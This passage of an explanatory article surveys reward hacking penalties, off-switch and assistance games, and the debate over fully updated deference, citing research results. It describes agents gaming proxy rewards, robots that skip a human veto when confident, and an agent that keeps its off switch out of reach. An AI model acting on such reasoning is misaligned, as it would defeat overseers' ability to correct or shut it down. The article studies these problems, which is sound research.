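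Nobody yet knows how to build this imitator for a large neural network. The exact version has to track every hypothesis, while ordinary training produces a single model that fits the data well. An ensemble could stand in for the set of plausible hypotheses, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers every relevant possibility. That argument would be hard to make because members of an ensemble often share their errors. The agent may also find no plan that fits its budget, and someone then has to be available to help. Cohen and colleagues had no experimental results for the method.

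### Penalising unfamiliar situations

A KL penalty on actions can miss harm that builds up gradually. Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of an insulin controller whose proxy reward counts the cost of insulin. At each step, the controller gives only slightly less insulin than the trusted policy would, but the patient's glucose eventually moves far outside the healthy range. They prove that almost no penalty based on actions alone can guarantee an improvement in true reward, and propose penalising differences in how often the agent and the trusted policy reach each situation.

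Their theory builds on their definition of hacking, which requires the proxy to have a correlation r, above zero, with the true reward in the situations that the trusted policy produces. Elsewhere the two may differ by any amount. Let t be how often the trusted policy takes a particular action in a particular state, and m how often the agent does. The chi-squared divergence is

χ² = Σ m²/t − 1

summed over all states and actions. If σ_true and σ_proxy are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the trusted policy, then

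gain in true reward / σ_true ≥ (1/r) × [ gain in proxy reward / σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) χ²) ]

The bound comes from splitting the proxy, measured in standard deviations, into r times the true reward and a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward. The remainder has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²), so a change of policy can raise its average by at most √((1 − r²) χ²). Any gain in the proxy beyond that must come from the true reward. For example, an agent might raise the proxy by one standard deviation with a χ² of 2. If r is 0.8, the true reward must rise by at least 0.19 standard deviations. If r is 0.5, the bound is negative and does not guarantee any improvement.

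The agent therefore maximises its proxy return minus λ√χ², with λ = σ_proxy √(1 − r²). √χ² rises much faster than KL divergence when the agent does something the trusted policy almost never does. If the robot always replaces the desk, its KL divergence is 13.8 nats, but its √χ² is about 1,000. With λ = 3, the KL penalty is 41 points and the chi-squared penalty is 3,000, while the gain is 40. Chi-squared divergence also closes the loophole for heavy-tailed errors, provided the proxy's variance is finite. The policy that gained 1,500 points with a KL divergence of 0.00005 nats has a χ² of about 10¹⁵.

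Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty on five tasks in which the proxy correlated with the true reward until an agent optimised it:

- **Traffic:** The proxy is average speed and the true reward is short commutes. An agent without a penalty blocked the motorway's on-ramps so that cars already on the motorway could move freely.
- **Pandemic:** The agent sets lockdown rules, and the proxy leaves out their political cost.
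- **Glucose:** The proxy is cheapness and the true reward is the patient's health.
- **Tomatoes:** A robot waters plants on a grid, but the proxy also rewards standing in a sprinkler, from where every plant looks watered.
- **Chatbot:** The proxy is a small reward model, and a larger one stands in for the true reward.

The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with traffic and glucose in thousands.

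| Task | Trusted policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

The chi-squared penalty did best among the three proxy-trained agents on every task, though its lead on the chatbot task was small. A chatbot's whole response counts as one action, so penalising actions is the same as penalising situations in that task. The last cell is empty because Laidlaw and colleagues found that an agent could hack the larger reward model too.

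These results make all the penalties look better than they would in practice, because the experimenters chose the best λ for each using the true reward, which a designer relying on a proxy usually can't measure. The agent also can't compute χ² directly, so it has to train a second network to distinguish its own situations from the trusted policy's. That network is least reliable in situations the trusted policy rarely reaches.

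### The worst reward that still correlates

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, by Liu, Sun and Zheng, starts from the same definition but plans for the worst case. It considers every reward function that has correlation r with the proxy under the trusted policy, and looks for the policy whose lowest return under any of them is highest. If every reward function has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the trusted policy, and g is the agent's average proxy reward, that lowest return is

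r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²)

Worst-case planning over this set of goals therefore penalises the agent for leaving familiar situations. The correlation doesn't limit how low the reward can be in a situation the trusted policy never reaches, so the worst case there is infinitely bad.

This is the exact worst case, while Laidlaw's formula is a lower bound that can fall below it. Both are positive exactly when g exceeds √((1 − r²) χ²), so they certify an improvement for the same policies, though they can rank those policies differently.

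Liu, Sun and Zheng ran both methods on the same five tasks. Their trusted policies scored somewhat differently from Laidlaw's, so the figures below can be compared only with one another. Worst cases are in standard deviations and leave out situations the trusted policy never reached. True rewards for glucose are in thousands.

| Task | Worst case, Laidlaw's method | Worst case, max-min | True reward, trusted policy | True reward, Laidlaw's method | True reward, max-min |
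|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −19,600 | −268 | −1,004 | −666 | −750 |
| Pandemic | −5.3 million | −63 | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 |
| Glucose | −27.5 | −1.7 | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 |
| Tomatoes | −1.5 | −1.4 | 6.0 | 9.1 | 8.2 |
| Chatbot | −1.8 | −0.1 | 16.0 | 16.5 | 16.3 |

Max-min planning greatly improved the worst case in four of the tasks. Its true reward was better in two tasks and worse in three. Part of the difference came from training the second network more thoroughly, which also improved the worst case of Laidlaw's method. An ensemble of reward models, tested only on the chatbot, scored 16.1, barely above the trusted policy.

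However, every worst case in the table is negative, while the trusted policy's worst case is zero, because every reward function in the set averages zero under it. So by the method's own standard, the agent would have done better copying the trusted policy. Either training ended well before the agent reached the best policy or the estimates of χ² were poor. The max-min policies are less vulnerable to a bad reward function than Laidlaw's, but they are not guaranteed to improve on ordinary behaviour.

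A second version gave better guarantees by limiting the candidate rewards to weighted sums of known features, with no negative weights. Liu, Sun and Zheng tried it in two tasks using the features in the proxy, and its worst case was positive in both, at 0.20 for traffic and 0.65 for the pandemic. With the features of the true reward, which include commute times and political cost, the worst cases fell to −0.12 and −0.17. As with other lists of candidate goals, the protection failed when the list left out something people cared about.

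Both methods also need a value for r, which nobody can measure without knowing the true reward. A wrong value can make the worst case much worse. In the traffic task, a policy trained for a correlation of 0.9 had a worst case of −95,100 when the correlation was really 0.3, compared with −268 for a policy trained for 0.3. Liu, Sun and Zheng suggest starting with a moderate value.

### What closeness gives up

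A penalty for departing from the trusted policy applies to good departures as well as bad ones. Suppose a robot could fit a folding shelf that the owner would love, but the cleaner would think of doing this on only one evening in a million. The penalty for fitting the shelf is 13.8 nats, the same as for replacing the desk.

These penalties limit performance more when the best plans differ from ordinary behaviour. In Laidlaw's traffic and glucose tasks, the chi-squared penalty kept about 85% of the improvement over the trusted policy that training on the true reward achieved. In the pandemic task it kept 11%, which suggests that good lockdown rules were far from the trusted ones. Cohen and colleagues accept the same limit for their own proposal. They expect it to allow an agent that is decently better than people and not catastrophic, but say they have "no roadmap to A+ performance".

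Penalizing departures from a trusted policy also preserves any faults in that policy. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studies training with an automatic checker that accepts some wrong answers. In one experiment, training alone reduced the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Adding a strong KL penalty cancelled this benefit and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%, because it kept the model close to its original mixture of right and wrong answers.

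Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that no choice of penalty removes the problem in general. They also consider a checker that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. If one group of accepted answers is correct and another is wrong, the training record is the same as it would be if the reverse were true. A penalty that uses only the policy and the checker's verdicts therefore acts identically in both cases, so if it makes wrong answers rarer in one, it makes correct answers rarer in the other. Such a penalty can limit how much the agent's behaviour changes, but it can't ensure that the change is an improvement.

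Designers can recover some of the lost performance by replacing the trusted policy with the current one partway through training, which resets the divergence to zero. In theory, doing this in k stages leads to the same final policy as dividing λ by k. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that the proxy reward ended up about where this predicts, but the true reward was significantly higher than in a single stage. The path that training takes therefore matters as well as the penalty. But after the first reset, the penalty keeps the agent close to a policy that has already learned from the proxy. If that policy has begun to move the owner's post under the sofa, the penalty will help preserve that behaviour.

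## Asking people and deferring to them

A penalty for unusual behaviour treats a folding shelf that the owner would love much like the loss of her late father's desk, but the owner could tell the two apart immediately. An agent that is uncertain about its goal often has a reason to ask her, because her answer could change which plan scores highest.

### What an answer is worth

In the earlier example, the tidying robot gave the clear-surfaces goal (A) a probability of 0.6 and the easy-to-find goal (B) 0.4. It chose sealed boxes (X), worth 100 under A and −120 under B, for an average of 12, over washing the cups (Y), worth 10 under both. If it can first ask which goal is right, it will pick X after one answer and Y after the other, so it expects

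0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 10 = 64

The answer is worth 52 points, so the robot should ask unless the interruption costs the owner more than that.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, traces the general result to a 1967 theorem by the statistician I. J. Good:

Σ P(answer) × (best expected score given that answer) ≥ best expected score now

The proof starts from the plan that is best now. The robot can still carry it out after any answer, so the best score given each answer is at least this plan's score given that answer. Averaged over the answers, this plan's score is the same as it is now, so the average best score after asking is at least the best score now. The two are equal only if the plan would remain a best choice whatever the answer, in which case the robot gains nothing by asking.

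### The off switch

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) apply this reasoning to an agent that people may want to stop. A robot can carry out a plan immediately, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait for a person to either let it proceed or switch the robot off. The person knows the plan's value to them, U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over U. Being off has a value of zero.

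For the sealed boxes, acting at once is worth 12 on average and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, an informed owner allows the boxes under A and vetoes them under B, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60. This is 4 points less than the value of asking about the goal, because a veto switches the robot off and it can't wash the cups.

Waiting for someone who never makes mistakes is worth the average of max(U, 0). Since max(U, 0) is never below U or below 0, its average is at least as high as the value of acting and the value of switching off. It is higher than both if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. This holds even for a confident robot. In an example from Neth, an assistant thinks that booking a hotel is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to its user, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and waiting for approval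 is worth 40.5.

The robot must also believe that the veto depends on U. If it believes the person interrupts at random, it never gains by waiting.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that strengthening this incentive by making the robot less certain than its evidence justifies lowers the value the robot produces, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. A robot with no idea what people want will rarely propose an action worth approving, even though it will wait for approval.

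### When people make mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. For a robot whose belief about U is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, they prove that

gain from waiting = σ² × (average slope of approval) − |μ| × P(correction)

The slope measures how much more likely the person is to approve as U rises. A correction is a decision that goes against the robot's best guess. So the robot waits if it is uncertain enough and the person's decisions follow U closely enough.

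Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow any belief about U and a person who chooses wrongly with some probability. Let G be the probability that the plan is good times its average value if good, and L the probability that it is bad times its average loss if bad. If the person errs equally often in both cases, the robot gains by waiting only when

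error rate < min(G, L) / (G + L)

| Plan | G | L | Highest error rate at which the robot waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed boxes, robot 60% sure of A | 60 | 48 | 44% |
| Sealed boxes, robot 99% sure of A | 99 | 1.2 | 1.2% |
| Neth's hotel | 40.5 | 0.5 | 1.2% |

A robot that has just met the owner will therefore defer to her even if she is careless. Once it is 99% sure of A, it packs the boxes without waiting if it thinks she errs more than about once in 83 decisions. That is sensible if the 99% is justified. In support, *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a result by Milli and co-authors that when people aren't perfectly rational, an agent acting on their inferred preferences can serve them better than one that follows instructions literally. Neth objects that the off switch was supposed to protect people whose robot has the wrong prior, but whether the robot waits depends on that prior.

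Wanting to learn is also different from being willing to defer. If the hotel user's answers are wrong 2% of the time, waiting and deferring to the answer is worth slightly less than 40, while hearing the answer and then deciding is worth exactly 40, because the assistant will book the hotel whatever the user says.

Good's theorem also assumes that the agent maximises expected value and is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Updating this way is computationally intractable in general. Neth points out that agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes may refuse free information because it could mislead them.

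The cautious rule that averages over the worst few per cent of cases is meant to protect people, but it can discourage an agent from consulting them. Suppose a plan is equally likely to gain or lose 100 points, doing nothing scores 0, and the owner's answers are right 96% of the time. A robot that looks only at the worst tenth of cases would act after a yes, because a 4% chance of losing 100 and a 6% share of gains average +20 within that tenth. Before it asks, however, there is a 2% chance that a mistaken yes will lead it to lose 100. The rest of the worst tenth scores 0, so asking scores −20 and the robot does nothing without asking.

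The theorem also assumes that asking changes nothing except the agent's beliefs. Neth notes that a proposal might change what the person wants, which could give the agent a reason to steer people toward preferences that are easier to satisfy.

### When each side knows something different

A person may be perfectly rational and still lack information that the agent has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an assistant has written code to delete files. The code works on only one version of the operating system, old or new. Only the assistant knows which version the code needs, and only the user knows which version she has. All four combinations are equally likely, and refusing to run the code is worth 0.

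| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| User has the old version | +3 | −5 |
| User has the new version | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, a user with the old version refuses, because running the code would be worth −1 on average. A user with the new version approves, for an average of 2. This policy is worth 1 overall. The pair does better, at 1.75, if the assistant runs old-version code immediately and waits only with new-version code. The assistant then avoids the off switch in half of all cases, even though it shares the user's goal and she makes no mistakes.

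Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant can always defer without loss if it knows nothing relevant that the person doesn't also know, or if it can tell her everything it has observed. In other cases, giving the person more information, giving the assistant less, or allowing limited communication between them can make the best assistant defer less often. Informing the person or allowing communication never lowers the pair's best expected payoff, so a designer who measures only performance could weaken the off switch without noticing.

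### Assistance games

The off-switch game is a small case of an assistance game, in which a human and an agent share a reward function that only the human knows. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, define one by the following parts:

- a set of states, and the probabilities with which the two players' actions lead from one state to another
- a set of actions for the human and another for the assistant
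- a set of possible goals θ, and a shared reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) that depends on the state, both actions and the goal
- a probability distribution over starting states and goals
- a discount factor γ

The human's policy can depend on θ, but the assistant's can depend only on the states and actions so far. Together they try to maximise

E[ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ R(sₜ, a_H,ₜ, a_R,ₜ; θ) ]

If the human's policy is fixed, the assistant faces an ordinary planning problem in which the goal is a hidden part of the state. Asking, watching and waiting are worth doing whenever they improve the assistant's later help, so they need no special reward.

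Such games are hard to solve, and earlier work mostly used about ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals in a version of Minecraft, where an assistant helps a person build a house without seeing the plan. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns 1 point, and each incorrect one loses 1.

A standard reinforcement learning method learned to do almost nothing, because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could encourage it to stop the human from acting so that it can do the work itself. Their method, AssistanceZero, trains a network to predict the finished house and the human's next actions, then uses these predictions in a tree search. The table gives results with a simulated human.

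| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Trained to imitate an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When a player removed one block from a wall that was too high, the assistant removed the other excess blocks.

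The choice of human model mattered. One model that approximated noisy rationality predicted real people's actions very poorly. It completed 79% of a house in three minutes, while people completed 25%. The most useful models combined imitation of recorded players with planning. These results support the worry that standard assumptions about human behaviour are wrong, but also suggest that data can improve them.

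The game carries less risk than a flat. A misplaced block loses one point, and anyone can remove it. The network also predicts the type of block at every location, so it can represent every possible goal, that is, any house that fits in the grid.

#### Reading actions as messages

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, July 2026) showed that ordinary goal inference can leave a person with no way to correct a robot, even when the true goal is among those the robot considers. In one example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. The goal is either to put both new blocks at the side or to put one at the side and one on top, in either order.

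Suppose the person wants the first goal, to which the robot gives a probability b. The person puts a block at the side. Someone with the first goal would always do this, and someone with the second would do it half the time, so the robot's new probability for the first goal is

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

If b is below a third, the result is below a half, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the wrong shape. If the person had started on top, the robot would have completed the wrong shape from the side. Assuming the person is more rational doesn't help, because both opening moves are perfectly rational under the second goal.

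The robot can correct this by assuming that people choose actions partly to reveal their goal. Someone who wanted the second goal would start on top because that is the clearer signal, so a block at the side must mean the first goal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible joint strategy if each goal has its own signal and the person loses nothing by signalling. It takes as little computation as planning with a known goal.

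They tested only this block-building example, with simulated people. A real person who wanted the second shape might start at the side without meaning anything by it, and a robot expecting signals would misread that move. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer that such a robot at least responds more to what people do, which gives people more control over the outcome.

#### Learning to work together

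A person and an assistant may instead have to develop their signals through practice. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies T rounds of play in which the person's goal may change each round. The assistant sees the person's action, responds, and then sees the reward. Even with only ten goals and ten actions for each player, there are 10²⁰ pairs of policies, too many to try them all.

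They give efficient learning methods for both players. The total reward is at least a fraction 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as T^(3/4) over T rounds. If the players agree on a code beforehand, the shortfall grows only as √T. Halving the shortfall per round then takes about 4 times as many rounds, instead of 16 times as many. No efficient method can guarantee a larger fraction unless RP and NP, two classes of computational problems, are equal, which most researchers think is false.

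These guarantees require both players to follow suitable learning methods and the assistant to observe the true reward after each round. They also apply only to the total reward across rounds, so an assistant could meet the 63% standard and still ruin something irreplaceable in one round out of thousands.

### Choosing what to ask

A robot with thousands of candidate goals needs a way to pick good questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) adds questions to inverse reward design, which treats a written reward function as evidence of what its designer meant. The agent shows a person a small set of reward functions, and the person picks the one that would produce the best behaviour in a training environment. The agent chooses the set with the highest expected information gain:

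H(answer) − average over true rewards of H(answer | true reward)

H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability in bits. A good question has an answer that the agent can't predict now but could predict if it knew the true reward. If the agent assigns probabilities of 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, it gains 0.97 bits by asking a reliable owner which is right. If she answered at random, her answer would be even less predictable, but the agent would gain nothing.

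A question's information gain can differ from its value. Asking the owner whether she wants her books sorted by author or by colour may yield a full bit of information but have no effect on the choice between X and Y. Two recent studies of AI assistants therefore use value. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) models a conversation as an assistance game and subtracts penalties for making the user read questions, write answers and receive the wrong help. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that a question with little immediate value may still be worth asking if its answer makes a later question useful.

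*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) extended active inverse reward design to batches of environments. The person answers the same question for each environment in a batch, and the agent plans cautiously while it is still learning. On 12-by-12 grids, the older single-environment method came close to the best performance after about 50 answers but never fully identified the reward. The batch method identified it after 10 to 30 answers, depending on the size and number of batches. In the best case, one question about ten environments was enough, because the same reward function has different consequences in different environments.

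During learning, the safe planner's caution kept its returns below the ordinary planner's until the agent was almost sure of the reward. It often stayed near its starting point and ignored routes that were both rewarding and fairly safe, a fault known as blindness to success.

In another test, each new batch contained features that had not appeared before, and the agent needed about 40 answers. But its reward functions already had a weight for each of these features, so it only had to learn the values of those weights. The answers also came from a program that knew the true reward. A person would have to judge unfamiliar reward functions from the behaviour they produce, which Liampas acknowledges is much harder.

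### Fully updated deference

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed that an error in the agent's set of reward functions can remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. (Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL, is an earlier name for assistance games.) The agent obeys because the command carries information about which actions are valuable. If its set of reward functions is wrong, it may conclude that the command contains no information it needs.

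Yudkowsky's problem of fully updated deference extends this to an agent that is still learning. Suppose three goals are equally likely to be the agent's true goal, and any plan it could carry out now would achieve one of them fully and the others not at all, so acting now is worth 1/3. If people would achieve half of the true goal after switching the agent off, shutdown is worth 1/2 and the agent seems to have a reason to accept it. But it could instead keep the switch out of reach, study people until it knows which goal is right, and then pursue that goal, which is worth almost 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noted the same gap in their model, where the veto is the robot's only source of information.

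The problem can begin before the agent finishes learning. If it can predict that it will one day know its goal, it already has a reason to protect its ability to act on that knowledge. Learning can also make the agent confident in a wrong goal, as when the tidying robot reached odds of 100,000 to 1. If a plan gained 10 points under that goal and lost 10 under the right one, the robot would respect the owner's veto only if it thought she made fewer than about one mistake in 100,000 decisions.

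Russell and Yudkowsky debated this in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). Russell argued that an agent could become certain of a terrible goal only if its prior ruled out everything better. If the prior missed the true goal only slightly, so that people got 99.9% of what was possible, he said they would still do far better than on their own. He also argued that "keep observing" is itself a plan, which the agent should submit for approval unless it is guaranteed to be harmless. Yudkowsky replied that an agent stops exploring when further evidence is no longer worth gathering, whether or not it is certain. He expects any learning rule that anyone can currently write down to end up far from human values.

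Ivan Vendrov replied that the problem is a wrong prior, since Yudkowsky's example gives the true goal a probability of zero. If the true goal is among those the agent considers possible and the agent reasons correctly, then it is right when it believes that staying on would serve people better, and switching it off would be a mistake by their own standards. Vendrov adds that training may favour agents that act effectively over agents with accurate beliefs. He doesn't claim that goal uncertainty is therefore a solution.

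Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer training AI from human feedback, accepts much of this but thinks the prior is the hard part. Many researchers hoped that if an agent was correctable, they wouldn't have to specify perfectly how it should learn human values. If an uncertain agent stays correctable only when its prior and its model of people are right, they still have to do that work. Christiano sees room for optimism if agents will take a long time to learn everything, or if they can learn to accept correction as one of the things people want.

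Rohin Shah is untroubled by the refusal itself, since good parents don't comply when a toddler in a rage wishes them dead. He also doesn't think that a well-specified agent would stop learning too early. An agent with a billion years ahead of it should spend a thousand of them on one bit of information if that bit has more than a one-in-a-million chance of doubling the value of the outcome. But nobody knows how to specify the list of goals and the model of human behaviour exactly, so he calls assistance games "math poetry about what we want". Small errors might be disastrous, though he doubts that an agent would easily overlook the abundant evidence that people don't want to be murdered. He doesn't work on these games mainly because modern training searches for a program that performs well, and designers can't dictate that the program should reason about uncertain goals.

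Vendrov and Christiano largely agree about the mechanism but disagree about how much it counts against the approach. Christiano's position is stronger for anyone relying on the off switch as a safeguard, because people need a safeguard most when the goal model is wrong. Vendrov's point still matters for diagnosis, because making the agent less eager to learn would leave the faulty prior in place.

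### A question the robot doesn't know to ask

Asking can protect the desk even if the robot thinks it very unlikely that the desk matters. Replacing it with drawers (Z) scores 50 under A and B but −1,000 under the true goal of leaving it alone (C). With C at 1%, averaging alone still favours Z. If the robot can wait for approval, G is 49.5 and L is 10, so it waits unless it thinks the owner errs more than about 17% of the time. Even with C at 0.1%, approval from a reliable owner is worth 1 point, which may be more than the robot loses by asking.

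With C missing from the list, L is zero. The robot is certain that the owner would approve, so it gains nothing by waiting, and any chance of a mistaken veto is a reason not to wait. It still has a reason to ask whether A or B is right, since the answer would raise its expected score from 50 to 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 50 = 80. If she chooses B, it replaces the desk. It would never ask about the desk itself, because no answer could change its probabilities. If she says "neither", the robot can only treat this as noise, since no goal on its list would lead her to give that answer.

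A designer can require approval for every plan, however much the robot expects to gain from it. Carey similarly recommends looking for systems that obey shutdown commands as long as one small, verified module works, even if the rest of the goal model is wrong. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no agent that maximises the expected sum of a single reward function can meet a standard set of requirements for accepting correction in every environment of a certain class. It proposes several rewards in strict order of priority, so that the agent uses the task reward only to choose among actions that the safety rewards allow. The pessimistic agent that hands over to a mentor also avoids relying on a complete list of goals.

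Requiring the owner's approval works only if she understands what she is approving. The robot's goal model represents her father's desk only as a table with things on it. The robot may ask whether she would like labelled drawers in the study, and she may say yes without realising that the plan affects the desk.
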